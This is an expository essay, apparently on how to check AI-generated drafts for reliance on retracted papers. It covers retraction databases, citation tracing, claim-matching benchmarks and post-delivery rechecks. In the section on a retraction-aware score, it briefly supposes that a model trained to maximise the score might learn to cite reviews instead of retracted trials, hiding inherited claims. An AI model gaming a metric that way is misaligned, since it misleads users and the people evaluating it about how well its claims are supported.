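Schneider's group has studied this disagreement for years. *Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Indexing* compares eleven databases, and by Tesseract Academy's account only 41 of 83,317 items appeared as retracted in all of them. The number is low partly because the databases cover different fields. They include GEOBASE for the earth sciences, Compendex for engineering, and MEDLINE for medicine, so few papers could appear in all eleven. But agreement was still low when the study compared databases only on publications they cover.

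The group's earlier study, *Assessing the agreement in retraction indexing across 4 multidisciplinary sources*, measured missing flags in the same way. Among publications that at least one source listed as retracted, the flag was missing for 32% of those in Scopus, 7% of those in Crossref and 4% of those in Web of Science. *Challenges in Identifying the Retracted Status of an Article*, from 2021, reports a much worse figure for Web of Science, which had labelled only 82 of the 138 retracted articles it held. Scopus had labelled 73 of 146, and PubMed all 150. Web of Science may have improved between the two studies, or the samples may have differed.

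PubMed does less well against a larger list. In November 2026 Mohasel Arjomandi reported that PubMed flags 88.8% of the Retraction Watch papers that have a PubMed number, so a check against PubMed alone would miss about one in nine. PubMed's true coverage is probably somewhat higher, because the comparison used a Retraction Watch file from 30 October but PubMed's 2026 baseline, an annual file that the National Library of Medicine releases around the turn of the year. The baseline could not have included retractions announced between those dates. A research tool that updates its copy of PubMed once a year would miss them too.

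### Late flags and wrong flags

Databases can disagree because a journal has not finished a retraction. Retraction Watch's *When PubMed got it right, Elsevier got it wrong* (2025) describes papers in the journal *Contraception* that PubMed listed as retracted but the journal's website did not. The journal had probably labelled them as retracted when it sent PubMed a letter to the editor about them, but it had not retracted them. Alison Abritis, Retraction Watch's research director, noticed the mismatch in 2024 and wrote to the editor. More than a year later, an Elsevier ethics specialist replied that PubMed had "wrongly picked up" the letter as a retraction notice, but admitted that the journal had delayed the retractions. During that time, a program that gave the publisher's page priority over PubMed would not have flagged these papers.

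Retraction Watch's file gives the date of each notice but not the date staff added it, so the file alone isn't enough to measure how long a new retraction takes to appear there.

A checker can also flag papers that were never retracted. *(Non-)retracted academic papers in OpenAlex* (Hauschke and Nazarovets, 2024) found that OpenAlex had marked papers as retracted when they had only been corrected. Crossref's data distinguished corrections, expressions of concern and retractions, but OpenAlex put all of them into a single true-or-false field. One of the mislabelled papers was the 2020 article that introduced a PCR test for the virus that causes COVID-19, which had received only minor corrections. OpenAlex fixed about 2,300 records in March 2024, three months after the error began, but copies of its data from that period still have the wrong labels.

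OpenAlex's confusion of retraction notices with retracted papers has lasted longer. Tesseract Academy found that OpenAlex marks about 95% of retraction notices as retracted papers, while Crossref marks about 1% that way. OpenAlex mislabels the notice for *Nature*'s superconductivity paper, so an author who cites that notice to tell readers about the retraction could get a warning.

Retraction Watch is the wrong place to look for corrections. Its database had 73,519 records in October 2026, most of them retractions, while Crossref had about 475,600 update records of all types in August 2026. Farrah and Rabb's search showed that even a check of several databases would miss some corrections.

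A developer can reduce most of these errors by searching Crossref for both publishers' and Retraction Watch's records, checking PubMed as well for biomedical papers, and treating an OpenAlex flag as a reason to look further. OpenAlex now limits free use to roughly 1,000 requests a day, enough for about 20 drafts with 50 references each if each reference takes one request.

### Tools that already check references

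Zotero, EndNote and Papers already do part of this by including Retraction Watch data, according to *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis*. Zotero has done so since 2019. In *Retracted articles*, a thread on Zotero's forum, a user described a paper that both its publisher and Crossref had marked as retracted, and suspected that Zotero would miss papers like this because it relies on Retraction Watch alone. Tesseract Academy's count suggests there could be thousands of them.

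scite, a citation index that shows the sentences in which papers cite one another, has a reference check for manuscripts. An author uploads a draft, and scite flags any retracted papers in the reference list. This is close to what a checker for model output would do, except that the program would have to run it automatically on every answer.

The Feet of Clay Detector, part of Guillaume Cabanac's Problematic Paper Screener, looks for published articles that cite retracted papers. Cabanac has posted comments on more than 1,700 of these articles, asking readers to reassess them. Mohasel Arjomandi tested whether citing retracted work predicts a paper's own retraction. Journals later retracted 0.27% of biomedical papers with one retracted reference and 0.035% of those with none, a nearly eightfold difference. But 84% of the papers later retracted had cited no retracted work. A retracted reference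 is very weak evidence that an article is wrong, though it is a reason to read the article more carefully.

It might seem sensible for a checker to go one link further and also flag papers that cite retracted ones. That would produce a great many warnings. About 2.1% of the biomedical papers in Mohasel Arjomandi's data cited at least one paper that had been retracted by January 2024. If a model cited 50 such papers chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them did so would be

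1 − 0.979⁵⁰ ≈ 65%

Most of those warnings would be about passing mentions unrelated to the claim in the draft, and users would soon learn to ignore them.

### Consensus before and after

The best evidence that retraction data improve an AI research tool comes from MIT Technology Review's small test with 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Consensus cited 18 of them in June 2025. The company then added retraction data from publishers, data aggregators, its own web crawling and Retraction Watch, and in August the tool cited five of the 21.

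The test has no control group, and Consensus may have made other changes between June and August. Its answers also vary, as Labenbacher and colleagues found when they repeated their questions, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop of 13 papers. A fairer test would include similar unretracted papers, to check whether the tool had started citing fewer papers of every kind.

The article doesn't explain why five papers remained. Elicit had also cited five, and the company behind it told MIT Technology Review that it removes papers that OpenAlex flags as retracted. Tesseract Academy looked up 20,779 retracted papers in OpenAlex and found only 22 without a flag. At that rate, one would expect no missing flags among 21 papers. If Elicit was already removing flagged papers in June, the problem was more likely an old copy of the data or a second record of the same paper than a missing flag. Labenbacher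 and colleagues also suspect that research tools rely on databases they don't update often enough. The librarian Aaron Tay told MIT Technology Review that most academic search engines don't check retraction data in real time.

So a tool has to check a current retraction database each time it writes an answer, even if its developers removed retracted papers from its index the month before. In Tay's example of an uploaded PDF, the tool would also have to read the title or DOI from the file and check it like any other reference.

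### Whether a model heeds what it finds

A program can print its own warning beside the answer without relying on the model. It can also pass the lookup result back to the model and ask for a new draft, but experiments with outdated documents suggest that the model may not use the result.

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 questions on medicine, law, software and online platform policies whose correct answers had changed. For example, doctors used to recommend routine use of beta-blockers after some heart attacks. The team first asked each model the questions without any documents and kept those it answered correctly. They then asked those questions again with one outdated document in the prompt.

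A Llama model abandoned 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model 37%, even though the prompt gave the document's year and didn't tell the model to trust the document. When the prompt told them to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. The lower figures are a better guide to ordinary retrieval, because a model that follows such an instruction is doing what the user asked. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without documents, but it abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers when given an outdated document.

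Ahmed and colleagues then tested what would make models disregard an outdated document. For 50 of the changes, they gave a model the same old document twice and varied only the stated date of the question, so that the advice was current in one case and obsolete in the other. Dates alone made little difference. When the prompt also said when the advice had stopped applying, Qwen 2.5 72B switched to the newer answer in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B switched in 47 cases when this information was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a small table. Smaller models improved less.

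Gracia's test with EU laws supports this, although labels helped the smallest model, Mistral 7B, much less than the others. It chose the corrected wording only 65% of the time. A checker should therefore include a plain statement of what has changed, since a date in the metadata is unlikely to be enough. For example, it could add "The journal retracted this trial in October 2008 because the data were falsified. Do not use its results as evidence."

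A model may still repeat a retracted finding if the retracted text stays in the prompt next to the warning. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two Qwen models sets of four numbered statements and told them that a higher number replaced a lower one on the same subject. When the set contained the newest statement and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the team swapped one unrelated statement for one containing the obsolete answer, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 87.8% for Qwen 3 14B. In every new error, the model gave the obsolete answer.

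The new facts in that experiment were invented and often contradicted real ones. In one example, the new author of *The Marriage of Figaro* was Thomas Kyd, and the obsolete answer was the true author, Beaumarchais. The models may have been repeating what they learned in training, so the experiment is a poor test of age alone. It more closely resembles the case of an inherited claim, where the model learned the finding in training and the retrieved paper repeats it.

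None of these experiments used retracted papers, and a retraction notice usually gives no replacement answer. The experiments still suggest a cautious design in which the program replaces the retracted paper's text in the prompt with a short account of the retraction. Other papers in the search results may still repeat the finding, and a status check would not flag them.

### What a match means

What a program should do about a match depends on the reason for the retraction. Gracia grouped the reasons that Retraction Watch records for 12,651 retracted papers apparently present in peS2o:

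| Reason recorded | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Errors or unreliable results | 27% |
| Paper mill or manipulated peer review | 22% |
| Duplicated or manipulated images | 17% |
| Plagiarism | 11% |
| Duplicate publication | 10% |
| Falsified or fabricated data | 7% |

One notice can give several reasons, so the rows overlap. The table omits some reasons, such as authorship disputes. These disputes give no reason to doubt the result. For plagiarism or duplicate publication, the program should find the original paper and check that instead. If the data were fabricated, the paper provides no support for its claim. A draft should not rely on a paper-mill product either, even if its claim is plausible, because there is no good reason to believe that anyone did the experiment.

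Finding no match also means different things for different publishers. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) examines 46,087 retractions and finds that practice varied in every respect it measured. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large publisher of computer science, describes its threshold for retraction as "extremely high" and keeps an archive that outsiders can't inspect. Finding no match for an ACM paper is therefore less reassuring than finding none for a paper from a publisher that retracts more readily. Journals also occasionally reinstate a retracted paper, so a program should look for the latest notice.

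Lawyers have had a better system since 1873, when Frank Shepard began selling gummed labels that listed the later decisions affecting a case. Letter codes showed whether a later court had overruled, criticised or applied the case. A retraction checker could similarly distinguish between false data, copied text and a correction to one figure. The reasons for retraction listed by Retraction Watch would provide much of this information, but someone would have to decide which reasons undermine a finding.

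The program also has to read the sentence in which the model cites the paper, because citing a retracted paper as retracted is legitimate, and ICMJE's rules explicitly allow it. Tesseract Academy proposes grading every citation made after a retraction as severe, and counts 1,171 such citations for Wakefield's *Lancet* paper. But most works that cited that paper between 2011 and 2018 mentioned a retraction, so for this paper, grading by date alone would probably penalize mostly authors who had cited it properly. As a simple check, the program can search for Hsiao and Schneider's keywords near the citation. If it finds one, it can ask a person or a second model to read the passage before it issues a warning.

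## Tracing a claim that does not cite the retracted paper

Suppose a user asks a model whether omega-3 fats help people with COPD, and the model answers that they reduce inflammation. The trial that *Chest* retracted in 2008 for falsified data reported the same finding. A program that checks references against a retraction database can catch the claim only if the model cites a retracted paper for it.

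### One claim in three drafts

**The draft cites the trial.** The program looks up the trial's DOI, finds the retraction notice and warns the user.

**The draft cites a review that relied on the trial.** The review has no retraction notice, so the program passes the claim. A model could cite many papers in this way. Jodi Schneider's team found 148 direct citations of the trial, and the University of Illinois reports 2,542 second-generation papers, which cite the trial only through another paper. Most of these probably don't repeat the claim, but no database marks the ones that do.

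**The draft cites nothing.** The program has no identifier to look up. Scientists leave out references too. *Towards Knowledge Maintenance in Scientific Digital Libraries with the Keystone Framework* (Fu and Schneider, 2020) mentions an earlier study in which eight of 115 review papers cited no literature for the questionable statement that iron levels rise in Alzheimer's disease.

Nobody seems to have counted how often models produce each kind of draft. A research tool that attaches a reference to every sentence should rarely leave a claim uncited, while a chatbot answering a casual question often will.

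When a status check misses a claim, a program can trace it by following the references of the papers that the draft cites or by comparing the claim with an index of findings from retracted papers.

### Following references

To follow references, a program needs the claim, the papers that the draft cites for it, a citation index, a current list of retracted papers and a limit on how many links to follow. It would then:

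1. Get the reference list of each cited paper.
2. Compare every entry with the list of retracted papers.
3. For each match, find the sentence that cites the retracted paper and check whether it states the draft's claim.
4. If there is no match and the limit allows, find the sentence that states the claim and repeat the search from the papers cited there, skipping any it has already checked.
5. Output each chain from the draft to a retracted paper, with the sentences that pass on the claim.

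For the draft that cites a review, step 2 finds the omega-3 trial in the review's reference list, and step 3 finds the sentence about inflammation. The program can't start on the draft that cites nothing.

The program skips papers it has already checked so that it doesn't run forever. When van der Vet and Nijveen mapped the papers that cite the retracted SIRT2 study directly or indirectly, they found cycles, in which a chain of citations leads back to a paper already in the chain.

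The number of lookups grows quickly with each link if the program follows every reference. In Mohasel Arjomandi's biomedical data, papers that cite no retracted work have a median of 34 references. A draft with 50 references would need about 1,700 lookups (50 × 34) for one link and 57,800 more for the next if each paper had that many.

But a developer can do much of this in advance. Mohasel Arjomandi used one rented machine with eight processor cores to identify the papers that cite retracted work in a graph of almost two billion citation links. After that, steps 1 and 2 take a single lookup per cited paper. Step 3 takes more work, because the program needs the full text and a person or a language model has to read the passage.

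Tracing also fails when citation data is missing or wrong. Mohasel Arjomandi's graph depends on publishers depositing reference lists with Crossref, and 17% of the retracted papers in the Retraction Watch database have no match in it. Many web pages have no reference list at all. An author may also have cited the wrong paper, so the chain ends at a study that never reported the finding.

*SurveyGen-I* (2025) describes a working system that does something similar while writing literature surveys. It searches retrieved passages for citation markers, such as "[17]", and uses a language model to pick out those that refer to an original contribution worth tracing. It then tries to find the original paper and adds its abstract to the prompt, so that the survey doesn't depend on someone else's summary. To handle retracted work safely, this step would need to check whether the original paper has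 been retracted. Otherwise, a system that traced the omega-3 claim to its source would add the falsified trial's abstract to the prompt.

*The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking* (2025) proposes following direct and indirect citations to the earliest source of evidence, mainly to establish how old the evidence is. It recommends tracing only citations that could affect the verdict on a claim. It also suggests that early studies should assume authors generally cite properly, because checking whether every reference supports its sentence could go on indefinitely. This assumption is reasonable for a prototype, but a finished tool would have to check the references.

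### How many drafts would trigger a warning

A program that stopped after step 2 would warn about most long biomedical drafts. About 2.1% of recent biomedical papers cite retracted work, so a draft that cites 50 recent biomedical papers would get an average of 50 × 0.021 ≈ 1.05 warnings. If the references are independent, the draft has about a 65% chance of getting at least one.

The references in a real draft aren't independent, because they share a subject and some subjects have far more retractions than others. So the warnings would be concentrated in fewer drafts, but the average would still be about one per draft. A draft that cites many reviews would probably get more warnings, since reviews tend to have long reference lists.

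The result depends heavily on which papers the program flags:

| The program flags a cited paper if it | Share of papers flagged | Chance of a warning with 50 references |
|---|---|---|
| cites a paper in a year after its retraction | 0.5% | 22% |
| cites any retracted paper | 2.1% | 65% |
| cites a paper that cites a retracted one | 4.9% | 92% |

The top row uses Mohasel Arjomandi's figure for biomedical papers from 2000 to 2023. This rule leaves out everything that authors wrote before the retraction, which for the TIGIT study would be 469 of the 529 citations.

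The bottom row uses Huang and colleagues' counts, which cover all fields up to 2013. Only 0.4% of the papers in their data cite retracted work directly, so the share at two links is probably well above 4.9% in recent biomedicine. Huang and colleagues want tools to track indirect citations and plan to build one. A tool that flagged papers by their links alone would flag almost every long draft.

Few of these warnings would concern the claim in the draft. Papers that cite retracted work have a median of 51 references. If a draft repeated one referenced statement at random from such a paper, there would be about a 1 in 51 (2%) chance that it came from the retracted reference. At that rate, 1,000 drafts would produce 1,050 warnings, of which about 20 would concern the draft's claim. The estimate is crude because drafts often repeat a paper's own results instead of its background statements, but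 it suggests that a tracing program is of little use unless it reads the citing sentence.

### Searching an index of retracted findings

The other method ignores the draft's references, so it can work on all three drafts. It requires an index with one entry for each finding of each retracted paper. An entry would contain the finding in a sentence or two, the population studied, the direction of the effect, the paper's DOI and the reason for the retraction. For each claim in a draft, the program would:

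1. Search the index for entries with a similar meaning.
2. Rank the closest ones with a slower, more accurate model.
3. Ask a language model whether any of them states the same finding about the same population.
4. Output the matching papers and their retraction notices, or report that it found no match.

The model that wrote the draft can't replace the index. The offline models Thelwall tested failed to recognise more than 80% of retracted papers as retracted, even when given the title and abstract.

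Nobody seems to have built such an index or a benchmark for claims inherited from retracted papers. The closest benchmark comes from CheckThat!, an annual competition in automated fact-checking. In the task that Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026), in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, describe, a program reads a social media post that mentions a study without linking to it. The program must find that study among candidate papers, of which there were 10,000 in 2026. The measure is the mean reciprocal rank over the top five results:

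MRR@5 = (1/N) × Σ 1/rankᵢ

Here N is the number of posts and rankᵢ is the position of the right paper for post i. A post scores 1 if the right paper comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and 0 if it isn't in the top five.

*Claim2Source at CheckThat! 2026* (Schreieder, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that placed first among 37 teams in 2026. Its three stages are much like steps 1 to 3 above. A 7-billion-parameter model compares the meaning of the post with each paper's title, abstract, authors and journal, and keeps the 100 best matches. A second model reorders those, and a third, Kimi K2.6, reads the top ten and picks the paper that best supports the claim. On the validation data, the average score across English, German and French was 0.64 after the first stage, 0.74 after the second and 0.76 after the third. Matching by meaning helps a great deal, since searching for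 shared words alone scored only 0.43 even in English.

The system's final score for English posts was 0.78. That score alone doesn't reveal how often the right paper came first. If all the other right papers came second, the share f in first place would satisfy

f + (1 − f)/2 = 0.78, so f = 0.56

The system put the right paper first for between 56% and 78% of posts. The upper figure assumes that it left the right paper out of the top five for all the others. It left the paper out of the top five for at most 22% of posts.

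That is good performance on a hard task, but inherited claims would probably be harder to trace. Posts often contain clues to their source that a chatbot's sentence about omega-3 fats lacks. One example post in *MeVer at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) names the journal and the university behind a study of ivermectin, and Schreieder and colleagues tell one of their models to look for authors' and journals' names. An index of all 62,735 retracted papers in Mohasel Arjomandi's count would also be over six times as large as the competition's collection.

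A more serious difference is that every post in the competition has a correct match in the collection. Most claims in a draft have nothing to do with any retracted paper, so the program has to recognize when there is no match, which the competition doesn't test. If a program wrongly matched 1% of claims, a draft with 30 claims would have a 1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26% chance of at least one false alarm.

Stricter matching would reduce false alarms but miss findings that have changed as authors repeated them. Most publications that cited the 1980 letter about opioids left out that its patients were in hospital. A program that required the same population would miss their version of the finding, while one that ignored the population might match omega-3 fats for COPD with omega-3 fats for heart disease. Chen and colleagues found that papers citing both an original and an intermediary tend to be less faithful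 to the original when the intermediary is less faithful. Adding sentences from citing papers to each entry might therefore help, because the index would then include altered versions of the finding.

Checking a draft takes a moderate amount of computation. Building the index means extracting findings from tens of thousands of papers once, then adding new retractions. With the winning system's settings, checking 30 claims would take 3,000 comparisons in the second stage and 30 calls to a very large model in the third. Smaller models needed less computation but were less accurate.

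A match also doesn't establish where the claim came from. Several sound studies may have reported the same finding, and the model may have learned it from them. An index of retracted papers has no information about those studies.

### Whether the claim depends on the retracted study

Whichever method finds the link, the program still has to determine whether the claim depends on the retracted study. Fu and Schneider developed their *keystone framework* for a similar question about citing papers. They define a keystone statement as one whose unreliability would threaten the argument for a paper's main finding. A keystone citation is one that supports such a statement.

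They tested the framework on a programming error in a widely used method for working out the structure of molecules. The method's scripts gave different results on different operating systems, and the chemists who discovered this named ten recent papers that might be affected. Fu, a chemist by training, read all ten and found that six were safe. Three had cited the method only for a statistical step, two had used an earlier part of it that didn't involve the faulty script, and one had mentioned it as a successful example. The other four had used the affected calculation to support findings in their abstracts or conclusions. Those findings might still be correct, depending on which computers ran the calculation, information the papers didn't include.

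For the three papers that cited the statistical step, the support was in another paper that the method paper cited. Fu and Schneider call this *pass-through* support. It is another reason for a program to follow more than one link, as long as it traces the particular statement and not the whole reference list.

Automating this judgement is difficult. In 2020 Fu and Schneider expected that, for the foreseeable future, people would have to distinguish main-finding from pass-through support themselves. For comparison, they cite an estimate that trained curators need 10 to 20 minutes to map the claims and evidence in one article. Fu, Schneider and Blake tried to find keystone citations with software designed to label the role of each sentence in a paper, in *Finding Keystone Citations for Constructing Validity Chains among Research Papers* (2021). Language models have improved a lot since then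 and may do much better, but someone should test them on papers that experts have already classified.

A simpler clue is how much a paper says about the retracted study. Schneider told the University of Illinois News Bureau that the more deeply authors discuss a study, the more they are using it in their own argument. A program could prioritize papers that describe a retracted study's methods and results over those that mention it once in a list.

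If the claim does depend on the retracted study, the program should look for other evidence. As of 2020, no other randomised trial had the same aims as the omega-3 trial, so the draft should drop that claim or explain that the trial was retracted. Fu and Schneider give a different example, a review of vitamin K for preventing fractures. Journals retracted three of its seven studies, which led to a correction of the review. Because four studies remain, a draft that cites this review can't just discard the claim, and someone has to recalculate the result without the retracted studies.

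A simple meta-analysis averages the trials' results, giving more weight to the more precise ones:

pooled effect = Σ wᵢ θᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 / SEᵢ²

Here θᵢ is the effect in trial i and SEᵢ is its standard error. Suppose three trials, each with a standard error of 2, found improvements of 8, 1 and 0 points. The pooled effect is 3.0 (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 5.3), which is statistically significant. If a journal retracts the trial that found 8 points, the pooled effect falls to 0.5 (−2.3 to 3.3) and is no longer significant. If it instead retracts the trial that found 1 point, the pooled effect rises to 4.0 (1.2 to 6.8) and still supports the claim. In both cases the draft cites the same review, and the program finds one retracted trial in it.

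Xu and colleagues did this for thousands of real meta-analyses, most of which kept both their direction and their significance. The odds of the effect changing direction were 2.6 times as high for a meta-analysis of ten studies as for one of 20 or more. Extracting the data took 60 trained student volunteers. A program doing the same work would first need each trial's numbers, which a review may give only in a figure.

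Other evidence counts only if it is independent of the retracted study. Five reviews that agree about omega-3 fats provide no additional evidence if they all rely on the same trial, so the program has to trace the supporting papers as well. It also has to avoid confusing the conditions of different studies. *FindLink* (2026) presents a system and a benchmark, GI-TraceBench, for judging what several sources jointly establish about a possible scientific connection. Its records link papers, claims and supporting passages, and include each study's scope and whether the evidence is for or against the claim. *FindLink* also describes two related projects. TROVE traces a text back to its source sentences, and GenProve has a model write an answer along with the source of each sentence. Such records would make it easier to check whether papers rely on the same study, but even a complete and accurate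 record could trace a claim to a falsified trial, so the program would also need retraction data.

*Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* points out that flagging a sound trial can delay good evidence, waste reviewers' time and damage reputations. It recommends using automated checks to choose which studies people examine first, and leaving the verdict to people. A sensible equivalent for a chatbot would be to tell the user that the claim may rest on a retracted trial and show the chain of citations.

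### A score that rewards leaving out the trial

Kargi Chauhan's retraction-aware score, from *Dead Science Walking*, makes none of these distinctions. With U for the retracted papers that a draft cites as support without a warning and S for all the papers it cites as support, the score is Rₐ = 1 − U / max(1, S). The three omega-3 drafts would score as follows, if the two with references cite 20 papers each:

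| Draft | U | S | Rₐ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the trial and 19 sound papers | 1 | 20 | 0.95 |
| Cites a review of the trial and 19 sound papers | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Cites nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three drafts make the same unsupported claim, but only one loses points, and it is the only draft whose reference list leads a reader to the retraction. Training a model to maximise this score might teach it to cite reviews instead of trials, which would make inherited claims harder to catch.

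The score also varies little in ordinary use. Chauhan estimates that a system citing broadly from the literature may often score about 0.998, or one retracted paper in every 500 citations. Chauhan acknowledges that this score isn't reassuring by itself, and expects the measure to be more informative for contested subjects where retractions are common.

A better score would count claims instead of citations. It could be 1 minus the share of a draft's claims that lose their support when the retracted studies are removed. The three omega-3 drafts would then get the same penalty for this claim if they made the same number of claims. But a retraction database alone isn't enough to calculate that score, because someone would have to trace every claim and judge the remaining evidence. The simple score is still useful, but a perfect result doesn't mean that a draft is free of retracted findings.

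### Papers that journals have not yet retracted

Even perfect tracing can find only retractions issued by the time of the check. Mohasel Arjomandi found a median of about 2.7 years between publication and retraction for biomedical papers retracted after January 2024. The retracted trials in Xu and colleagues' study had a shorter median, 21.3 months, but a quarter of them were retracted more than seven years after publication.

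The risk for any one draft is small. Journals retracted 0.041% of Mohasel Arjomandi's 10.5 million papers over two years and nine months. If a draft cited 50 of those papers at random, the chance that a journal would retract at least one in that time would be

1 − (1 − 0.00041)⁵⁰ ≈ 2%

If a company's tool writes 10,000 such drafts, about 200 would cite a newly retracted paper. This figure excludes drafts that cite a review of a newly retracted paper and drafts that cite nothing.

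Predicting which papers will be retracted is very difficult. Citation links help little, since most of the papers later retracted had cited no retracted work. Ranking papers by their journal's past retraction rate worked well during the mass retractions of late 2023, when 6.8% of the 1,000 papers ranked most at risk were later retracted. Four months later, the same method found only one retraction in its top 1,000.

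Reviewers can look for unreliable trials without waiting for a retraction. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* describes a Cochrane review of ivermectin in which the reviewers checked each trial against criteria such as prior registration, ethics approval and plausible results. They excluded more than 40% of the candidate trials, which changed the review's conclusions. Such checks take expert time, so they are more practical for a medical guideline than for a chatbot's answer.

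### Checking again after delivery

The alternative is to check again later, which takes little work if the tool has kept the right records. *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) describes SCEPTER, a system that turns medical papers into recommendations and stores the claims behind each recommendation and the publications behind each claim. If several papers make the same claim, it merges the duplicates but keeps all the sources. It discards any recommendation that it can't link to at least one claim and one publication.

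With records like these, a program doesn't have to repeat the whole search. When a journal retracts a paper, the program looks up which claims cited it, whether they have other sources, and which users received them. Journals retracted about 130 a month of the biomedical papers that Mohasel Arjomandi studied, so the daily workload would be light.

To cover a draft that cites a review, the tool would also have to store the studies behind the relevant statement in the review. A record of the review alone would miss a retraction of one of those studies, just as a status check would. For claims without references, the tool could compare each newly retracted finding with the stored claims. This reverses the index search and needs only a few comparisons per claim each day. But the tool would have to keep users' drafts, or at least their claims, and some users won't want that.

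Delivering the correction may be the hardest part, because the user may have already closed the conversation and copied the text into a report or a lecture. Huang and colleagues count 88 flagged articles, 44 replies and only 11 corrective actions in the trial in which Avenell, Bolland and colleagues alerted authors and editors to retracted studies in reviews and guidelines. Chatbot users have no journal to publish a correction in, but many could fix their own copy in a minute if the alert quoted the sentence and explained what had changed.
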